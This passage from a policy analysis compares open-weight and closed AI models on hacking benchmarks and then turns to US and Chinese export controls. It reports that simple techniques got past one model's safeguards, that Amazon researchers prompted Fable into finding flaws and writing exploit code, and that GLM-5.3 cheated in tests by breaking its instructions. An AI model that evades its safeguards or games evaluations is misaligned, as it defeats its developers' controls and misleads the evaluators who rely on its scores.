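Outsiders can't inspect private questions, and CAISI has a potential conflict of interest because it is part of the US Commerce Department and the US government regards Chinese AI as a rival. There are still some reasons to trust its results. CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test, so it probably set the model up correctly. The forum post *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, similarly found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones.

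Some of CAISI's results are more favourable to Chinese models. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model about six months behind the frontier overall but only four months behind in hacking. It matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, the same model the British institute had picked for its short tasks.

Another dispute is about elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best by choosing suitable instructions, tools and settings. AISI acknowledges that it did no special elicitation on the open models and so probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics without a set of instructions that Z.ai had supplied. An intelligence service could spend months adapting one model to one kind of work, so it would probably get better results from it than a testing institute does in a few weeks.

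These tests also ran the closed models without the outer safety filters that most customers face. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 this way, and the British institute did the same with Mythos 5. A foreign government that rents the public version has to get its requests past those filters. GLM-5.2, by contrast, never refused on ten tasks that involved building exploits. For offensive hacking, a government without special access may therefore get more from an open model than from a closed one that is several months ahead.

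The lag also depends on the task. In October 2026, Franzen reported, Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index, but Kimi failed on the British institute's hardest range, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded. A foreign ministry that mainly wants translation and summaries might see no lag, while the same country's intelligence service is still several months behind.

It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found in July that it had narrowed in hacking since 2025, and in December that it had roughly held steady. Epoch AI's averages for general ability rose from three months to four, and *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. These changes are about as large as the differences between tests, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

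### Was Kimi the first to match Mythos?

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It had trained the model on practice hacking tasks, and considered it so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). On 29 September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that models with abilities similar to those of Claude Mythos Preview were now available to malicious users. It also reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

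But ten weeks later, AISI called Kimi K3.1 Pro "the first open weight model to reach this capability level". The two comparisons use different Anthropic models, Mythos Preview from April and Mythos 5 from June. That probably explains only a little of the conflict, because Epoch AI judged Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests.

The kind of test probably explains more, because Anthropic was writing about exploits for particular programs, whereas the institute measured whole intrusions into a network. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). CAISI had earlier measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 21.4% for GLM-5.2. The set-ups may have differed, but the scores support Anthropic's comparison.

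GLM-5.3 did less well on longer attacks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security research firm Irregular found that it completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but the leading closed models did better. The older GLM-5.2 was also closer to the frontier on short tasks than on cyber ranges. Most likely, then, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, and Kimi was the first open model to match a Mythos model at whole intrusions.

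Even the claim about exploits is not quite settled. If Epoch AI counted its six to seven months back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matched the frontier as of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Both companies also had something to gain from a high estimate. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours tighter chip controls, and Z.ai was advertising its product. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular also caught the model breaking instructions in separate tests, which is a reason to be careful with any score unless the testers checked how the model got its answers.

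### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these estimates use release dates, but a developer may spend weeks or months testing a working model before releasing it, or give it only to selected users. Anthropic, for example, supplied Mythos Preview to trusted defenders of important software instead of putting it on general sale. Testers can't compare models they don't know exist.

The leading country's own government may learn what new models can do much sooner than other governments. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in their "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography" that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had told the US government first. Martin reports that American agencies then issued a public warning. For a time, the US government knew about an ability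 that no published estimate of the lag took into account. That doesn't prove that American agencies use unreleased models, but they are in a better position to ask for them than any foreign government.

Beijing could make similar requests of Chinese developers. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 for at least two weeks before it published the weights, and there is no public record of the models that it or Moonshot has not released. The published lag therefore probably understates how far a dependent state is behind the governments of the producer states. For example, if the leading developers hold their best models for three months before release, a lag of four to seven months becomes seven to ten.

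### From months to capability

How much a lag matters depends on how fast the frontier is moving. AISI tracks the length of the longest hacking task that a model can finish 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 later beat that pace, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

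If the length of task that frontier models can handle doubles every d months, the frontier model can handle tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as a model L months behind it can. If d is 4.7, this factor is 1.8 for a lag of four months and 2.8 for a lag of seven. So when the best open model can reliably finish a five-hour task, the best closed model can finish one of 9 to 14 hours. If developers also hold back their best models for three months, the models they use themselves can handle tasks 2.8 to 4.4 times as long as the best open model can.

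Open models can trail the frontier by fewer months and still fall further behind in ability. In 2025 they lagged by six to ten months. With the eight-month doubling time that AISI estimated that November, this lag amounts to a gap in ability of a factor of 1.7 to 2.4. The 2026 figures give 1.8 to 2.8. The ranges overlap and both doubling times are uncertain, so the gap may not have grown, but the shorter lag is not good evidence that it shrank.

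For a state that needs a model to do a task of fixed difficulty, the lag only means a delay. If the length of task that models can finish keeps doubling every 4.7 months, an open model that can finish a five-hour task today will manage one of about 29 hours in a year, which is longer than "The Last Ones". Waiting doesn't help in the same way in a contest with another state, because the rival's closed model would by then manage tasks of 53 to 82 hours.

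Progress is also less smooth than a doubling time implies. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps it had seen, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warned that its July estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would make similar jumps. On the 32-step test "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. A Mythos model had already completed every step in six of ten attempts.

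Kimi's results in December suggest that open models have now made a similar jump. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027. If the lag stays at four to seven months, that would happen between April and July.

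## Which capabilities spread first?

Open-weight models caught up with the frontier first at working with text and then at programming. They caught up later, and less completely, at hacking. New cryptanalysis, the discovery of unknown weaknesses in encryption, comes last. So far, the publicly known examples come from American developers' closed models.

### The access effect and the performance effect

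Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper as chips and training methods improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two consequences. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model to that standard. The performance effect is that each developer gets a better model for the same money, so the developers with the largest budgets reach new capabilities first.

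In one example, a large company, a smaller one and an individual each keep the same budget. The large company is the first to train a model with some new ability. The smaller company can do so after another round of improvements, and the individual after a third, but by then the large company has moved on to abilities that the others lack. Training costs can fall sharply. An image recognition program that correctly classified 93% of a standard set of photographs cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

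For recent general-purpose models, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold every year. They combined 38 sets of tests into a single scale of ability, C, and assumed that C = k log F + b, where F is training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods. They estimated k at 0.168 from families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share the same methods and differ mainly in compute. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, which reduces the compute needed for the same C by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

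At constant chip prices, then, an ability that takes $300 million of compute today would take $50 million after one year and about $8 million after two. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year, which would lower the figures to $38 million and $5 million.

These figures are very uncertain. The three Llama families gave such different values of k that the yearly improvement could be anywhere from nothing to fiftyfold. At the slower rate that Woodward and Rogoyski use, the $300 million capability would still cost about $38 million in compute after two years. So a medium-sized state with a good developer might afford last year's frontier model, or it might have to wait another year. The calculation also leaves out researchers' pay and failed experiments. Ho and colleagues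 excluded distilled models, so their estimate does not cover the savings from training on another model's answers.

The performance effect can be seen on the same scale. Frontier models gained about 0.55 units a year, of which better methods alone would have given about 0.3. A state that matched the frontier today and then kept its compute constant would have a better model a year later, but it would be 0.25 units behind the frontier, or about five months of frontier progress.

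Pilz and colleagues' basic example assumes that all developers have the same methods and that nobody uses anyone else's model. But frontier developers keep many of their methods secret, which slows down their rivals, and other developers publish their weights. Publication matters much more to most governments, because they only have to wait until one developer that publishes its weights can afford to train a model with some ability, rather than until they can afford to train one themselves. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficiently as its previous generation of models. Once Moonshot published K3's weights, every government with enough chips could benefit from that improvement.

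### Text and code

In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, and compared it with older open models and with GPT-5. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | DeepSeek R1 (open, January 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (open, November 2025) | GPT-5 (closed, August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions in many languages | 82.7 | 83.2 | 87.7 |
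| Repairing real software | 25.4 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| Hacking puzzles | 16.7 | 40.0 | 73.5 |

DeepSeek R1 was within five points of GPT-5 on the multilingual questions, although it came out seven months earlier. Open models hardly improved on these questions during the rest of 2025, probably because they had little left to gain. Pilz and colleagues predict this pattern for tasks with a performance ceiling, where the leading models can't extend their lead and the others catch up. On software repair, the best open score more than doubled in ten months and came within seven points of GPT-5. On hacking puzzles, Kimi K2 Thinking also scored more than twice as high as DeepSeek R1, but it was 33 points behind GPT-5. The best open model on these puzzles, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was 24 points behind.

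Knowledge questions measure translation and summarising only indirectly. But the canton of Ticino's success with Apertus, a model far less capable than the leading ones, also suggests that many governments don't need the newest model for this work.

The same may be true of persuasive text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments. That passage does not compare open with closed models, and the targets of a real campaign, unlike people in an experiment, can ignore the text. Still, a propaganda office that only needs text as good as its own staff's can probably manage with an older model.

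A model can be fluent in a language and still answer political questions in it unreliably. When CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking questions in Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English. An intelligence service that used it to summarise Chinese political news would have to check the summaries for those talking points.

Open models caught up more slowly in programming, and the remaining gap depends on the test. In May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was still far behind GPT-5.5 on CAISI's private programming test. In October, Constantin reported much closer results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. These are Moonshot's own figures, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that the company took its competitors'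 scores from a mixture of leaderboards, company documents and its own runs, so the scores are not fully comparable. Even so, a government that wants help with ordinary programming probably loses little by using the best open model.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

An attacker who knows about a software flaw must still trigger it, gain some control over the program's memory, get past its protections and run code of their own choosing. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides this work into 16 milestones and tests nine models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. An automatic checker verified each milestone, so a model's claim of success was not enough to earn credit.

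Each model received a description of the flaw and the code that had fixed it, so the test measures what a model can do with a known flaw. Attackers can still use such flaws because many people are slow to install updates.

In May 2026, all nine models could reach the faulty code for nearly every flaw. Over three attempts per flaw, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 triggered 16 of the 41, GLM-5.1 triggered 13, GPT-5.5 triggered 27 and Claude Mythos Preview triggered 37. Running code of the attacker's choice was much harder. Mythos Preview did so for 18 flaws, and GPT-5.5 did so for one, using OpenAI's own agent software. None of the other seven models, open or closed, did so for any flaw.

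Finding an unknown flaw is a different skill, and there is less public evidence on it. Open models were about four or five months behind on AISI's short tasks as a whole, which include finding flaws. But Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 made progress on open-ended research into real software but produced no result that the firm could verify. Verification required a demonstrated effect on security, so K3 may have found real flaws and failed to exploit them.

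### The joint test of Kimi K3

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026 and published the results a week after its release, before Moonshot published the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers ExploitBench and "The Last Ones", the 32-step corporate network simulation.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
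|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws for which the model ran its own code, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Of the open models the institutes had tested, K3 was the best at hacking, but it was far behind the best American models. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so K3 could score 32% without ever running code of the attacker's choice, the most severe outcome. It did this in none of the 41 tasks, so its true success rate on flaws like these was probably below 7%. The best American models succeeded on nearly half of them.

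K3 did relatively better on the network. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

The institutes called the assessment preliminary. Hosting constraints limited which tests they could run on K3, and CAISI based its estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, notes that the American models behind the 76% average were unnamed. Those models also ran without their outer safeguards, so the results overstate what a foreign customer could get from them. The network had no human defenders, and K3 started with access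 to it, so one success in ten is weak evidence of its chances against a well-run organisation.

Irregular's separate test had similar results. K3 solved several of the shorter technical tasks and was the first open-weight model to complete one of the multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly tested model could complete any of these scenarios at the end of 2025. Closed models began to succeed in early 2026, so open models were roughly half a year behind.

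### What changed after July

By October, other open models had surpassed K3's result on exploits. GLM-5.3, released in August, scored 54% on ExploitBench. Moonshot then tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own set of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a program that runs code on web servers. The model had three attempts at each flaw, with the software's usual protections switched on, and succeeded only if it ran code of its choice. K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks, up from 33.3% for K3. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7%, according to Moonshot.

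Moonshot's test must be easier than ExploitBench, because K3 solved a third of it but completed no exploits on ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws. K3.1 Pro's 81% on Moonshot's test therefore doesn't mean that it could exploit four out of five flaws in Chrome. But the increase since July is large, and both scores come from the same test.

The order in which the last few abilities spread also became less distinct. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits in August, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, matched Mythos 5 on whole intrusions. In closed models the two abilities had arrived together in the spring of 2026. Mythos Preview built the 18 browser exploits, and AISI found that a newer version completed "The Last Ones" and, in three of ten attempts, "Cooling Tower", a range no model had completed before. So a government that downloads a model able to build difficult exploits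 should probably expect that model, or at least the next one, to be able to carry out a long intrusion.

New cryptanalysis is still an exception. Open models can solve some cryptography problems, and K3 completed several of Irregular's tasks involving cryptographic attacks, but such exercises have known solutions. The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 were new to the public and were found by unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Martin, Anthropic announced on 8 December that Claude would no longer help any customer with codebreaking. The US National Security Agency had reportedly been urging AI companies to limit such work. A foreign government therefore can't count on renting this ability, and there is no published series of scores that outsiders could use to estimate when it could download a model that has it.

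### Why hacking came later

The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's filtered answers, which would explain why K3 came close to leading models on general tests but did so badly on ExploitBench. However, K3's failure is weak evidence of distillation, because it was normal for a good general model to fail at this in the first half of 2026. In May, Anthropic's own Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had also failed to complete any of the 41 exploits, though their ordinary safeguards may have held them back a little. If the filters did hold K3 back, they delayed Moonshot by only about three months.

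A shortage of training data is another possible cause. The web contains plenty of ordinary text and code, but far fewer complete accounts of how an expert turned a flaw into a working exploit. Moonshot accidentally provided a good test of this explanation when it tried to make K3.1 Pro safer by removing security-related material from two stages of training while keeping the general programming tasks. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the exploit tasks, compared with 81% for the released model. The cuts doubled the failure rate but left most of the ability intact.

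Developers can also partly make up for a lack of example exploits by having a model practise on many software flaws. A computer can check whether each exploit works, so the model can learn from the attempts that succeed. This method is much harder to use for persuasive text because people have to judge the results, but the web already has plenty of examples of such text.

The compute that long tasks use explains less than it first seems to. An average attempt on ExploitBench cost $204 with Mythos Preview and about $5 with Kimi K2.6. Mythos Preview produced 18 successful exploits in 123 attempts, at a cost of about $1,400 per exploit. Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws, so the cost would hardly deter a government. Lee and Brumley also allowed every model up to 300 rounds of thinking and action, and many attempts stalled long before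 that limit, so more rounds would probably not have helped them much.

Reliability seems to matter more. If a model has the same chance p of completing each step of a 32-step intrusion and can't recover from a failure, it completes the whole intrusion with probability p³². It would need to complete each step about 93% of the time to succeed once in ten attempts, as K3 did, and about 99% of the time to succeed seven times in ten, as the best closed model did. These percentages are only illustrative, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often try again, but they show how a modest improvement at each step can make a rare success routine. This fits Irregular's judgement that K3 trailed the best closed models more in staying coherent over long tasks and recovering from setbacks than in basic security knowledge.

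Compute probably does matter in training a model to be that reliable. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, and practising long tasks takes a lot of compute because each attempt produces so much text. According to Maier, Moonshot used substantially more compute for reinforcement learning on K3.1 Pro than on K3. K3.1 Pro's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily as this training continued. The richest developers can pay for such training first, as the performance effect would predict, and others follow when it gets cheaper.

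Reliability and the compute needed to train it seem to best explain which capabilities spread first, while scarce data seems to matter less. Programming and hacking require much the same skills, so it is hard for a developer to release one without the other. Moonshot tried to do so with K3.1 Pro, but the model still solved more than twice as many exploit tasks as K3.

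## Can the producing states decide who else gets access?

Developers struggle to make a model that is good at programming without also being good at hacking, so a government worried about hacking may try to restrict access to the whole model. The United States and China can each stop their own companies from serving a foreign customer, sometimes within hours. But neither can recall weights that a company has already published, or stop the other's companies from supplying a customer it has turned away.

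### Chips, weights and services

A state can restrict exports of the chips used to train and run models, exports of model weights, or foreign use of models hosted as a service within its borders.

Chips are physical goods from a few suppliers, so officials can count them and stop them at a border. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, and later extended the rules to countries through which it thought chips might reach China. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because developers adapt their methods and the grey market is growing faster than the system meant to contain it. Even if smuggled chips make up a third of China's total, as Epoch AI has estimated, counting them raises Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute only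 from about 5% to between 7 and 8%.

An export control on model weights forbids a developer to send them abroad. It affects private deployments, where the supplier installs a copy of the model in another country, and companies that want to serve customers from foreign data centres. It does not affect people who rent the model over the internet, because the weights never leave the developer's machines, or weights that are already public.

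Controlling access to a service is the quickest method, because the developer can refuse a customer today and readmit them next week. But the developer has to know who its customers are, and resellers and false identities can hide that. Chatham House recommends combining service controls with limits on compute, because it assumes people will get around any single barrier.

### The 2025 framework

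In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which put the weights of advanced models under US export control for the first time. It sorted countries into three tiers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), eighteen allies kept essentially unrestricted access to American chips. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could get almost none. Everyone else faced a national cap on imported computing power. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, explains in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that approved companies could get their own allocations, which did not count against the country's cap.

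The rule on weights covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that a developer would need a licence to send such weights to any country, and that officials would start from a presumption of refusal. The rule also covered some closed models that foreign developers had trained with American technology, but it did not cover open-weight models.

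None of this took practical effect. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would withdraw the framework. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS promised a replacement, but Woodward and Rogoyski, writing in August 2026, found none in place.

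The threshold would have become outdated anyway. An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication. A chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second would need almost 8,000 years to do 10^26 of them, and 30,000 such chips would need about 96 days. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

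backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes the later rounds of training, and calls it bad news for any international agreement that relies on counting compute. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Mythos and Fable to lie above the line, and guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 lie below it. If so, the 2025 rule would have covered the models that worried Washington in June 2026, but not Opus 4.6, which was at the frontier in hacking that February.

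A government could keep lowering the threshold as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold every year. To cover the same ability in December 2026 as in January 2025, the threshold would therefore have to fall about 31-fold, to roughly 3 × 10^24 operations. At the slower rate that Woodward and Rogoyski use, it would have to fall about sevenfold. The South Korean consortium that trained A.X K1 on 1,536 chips for 73 days would have used nearly 4 × 10^24 operations if its chips ran at the speed assumed above. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 would then cover this national model, even though it is far behind the frontier. The original threshold misses many frontier models.

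*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for RAND (Sytsma, 2026), describes how authorities have to hold back more actors who want a capability as it gets cheaper. A threshold based on tests of ability would avoid this problem, but people can disagree about what a test shows, as they did in June 2026.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, both built on the same underlying model. It sold Fable to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that find and fix flaws in important software. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI. According to Compliance Week, the order told federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give them up to 30 days' access to a new model.

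Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, then found a way to prompt Fable into identifying several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June requiring it to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees.

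Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours. Its other models stayed available.

The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips to particular customers in China, but never one nearly this broad. The rule cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter also applied to Canadians and Germans.

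On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted a set of trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and institutions could use the model again, according to a source quoted in the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The same day, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and would supply the model only to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it had shared with the authorities.

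The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to major new models, to tell it promptly about serious misuse, and to set aside staff and compute for government testing.

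The two sides never agreed on how serious the problem had been. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that all eight other models it tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. But if it is right, the order did not keep foreign hackers from getting what Amazon's technique produced, because they could get it from a Chinese model.

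The US government may have had other motives. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* cites a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had got into Mythos and might copy its abilities. Others suspected a vendetta, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in February and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the June order. The request to OpenAI two weeks later makes it less likely that a vendetta was the only motive.

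The legal basis was doubtful. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, on dangerous information in its answers, and on any use of it. Export law fits controls on weights best. But foreigners who rent a model never receive its weights, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not go that far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that officials had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The Commerce Department could respond that distillation lets users extract part of a model's technology from its answers. According to the essay, this argument would probably fail, because the rules don't treat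 giving finished software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

A customer sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later. The legal doubts did little to protect foreign governments, since Anthropic obeyed the letter the day it arrived and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 without any public order. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that Washington has no standard process for judging such risks and no milder remedies. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have also accepted government approval of the customers for their most advanced systems. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* calls the result a de facto licensing regime. Any such regime has no public criteria, so an ally cannot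 tell in advance whether it qualifies.

### Which foreign bodies have been admitted?

Before the June order, Anthropic had started giving foreign organisations access to Mythos Preview, the earlier version. Early that month it expanded Project Glasswing from about 50 members to about 200. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that the new members included fewer than ten Indian bodies, some public and some private. India's IT ministry and software industry association had held meetings to seek access. Organisations from thirteen other countries also joined: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland.

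The programme exists to find and fix flaws before attackers can use them. Neither Anthropic nor the Indian members have disclosed the members' names. The June order named only the two newest models, so these organisations presumably kept access to Mythos Preview. Twelve of the fourteen countries had been in the top tier of the 2025 framework, and India and Switzerland in the middle tier. Anthropic therefore drew roughly the same line between close allies and other countries a year after the framework ended.

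Mythos 5 reached foreign partners later than American organisations. By the end of June, American organisations had regained access, but Anthropic was still talking to the government about admitting international ones. On 10 September an EU spokesman confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access and was testing the model, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The EU had to negotiate for that access. OpenAI had already given ENISA its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

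Britain's AI Security Institute has had better access. It helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch and has since published results for Mythos 5. Both it and ENISA are civilian bodies that test or advise on security. The public record doesn't show whether any foreign intelligence service has been given access.

ENISA got access to Mythos 5 about eleven weeks after the first American organisations regained it. About two months later, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed comparably in British tests, so ENISA's access was valuable only for a limited time. The terms also seem narrow, since permission to test a model or to search one's own software for flaws allows much less than an ordinary customer's contract.

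### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they would ban or restrict. Twenty-three concern AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the Communist Party-controlled newspaper Global Times, says the ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. Other technologies would need a licence. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country.

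AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft rules on AI exports cover companies that deploy a restricted model abroad, but not foreigners who use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The rules would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports.

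Under the exemption, Beijing permits governments to keep using the Chinese weights they have already downloaded. Access to new models is less certain because the draft rules still require a licence, though a simplified one. If the final rules match the draft, Beijing could probably delay or stop the release of a company's next model. Beijing already has some of this power. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October.

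The American order stopped foreigners from using a service, while the Chinese draft would leave services open and control the technology behind them. This would keep foreign customers on Chinese companies' machines, where the companies can see their requests and cut off their access. That may not be the purpose, since a country that wants to sell AI abroad has commercial reasons to exempt services.

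### Could Washington restrict Chinese weights?

The United States can't stop Moonshot from publishing a model, but it can restrict what American companies do with it. In July 2026, reports that the government was considering such restrictions alarmed much of the industry. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a letter on behalf of 179 founders and companies asked officials to distinguish between a service that a Chinese company operates and published weights that an American company runs on its own machines. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, were making the opposite case in Washington that week.

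Woodward and Rogoyski's August account records proposals and lobbying but no ban. In September, American agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese developers of distillation, but it does not forbid anyone to use their models.

A ban that covered only American companies would not stop a ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta from downloading the files. Washington's influence over chips might matter more. When BIS withdrew the 2025 framework, it also issued guidance about the potential consequences of letting American chips train or run Chinese models. Many governments would run Kimi on Nvidia hardware and want to buy more of it later. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of a deal for American technology.

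### Testing the theory of weaponised interdependence

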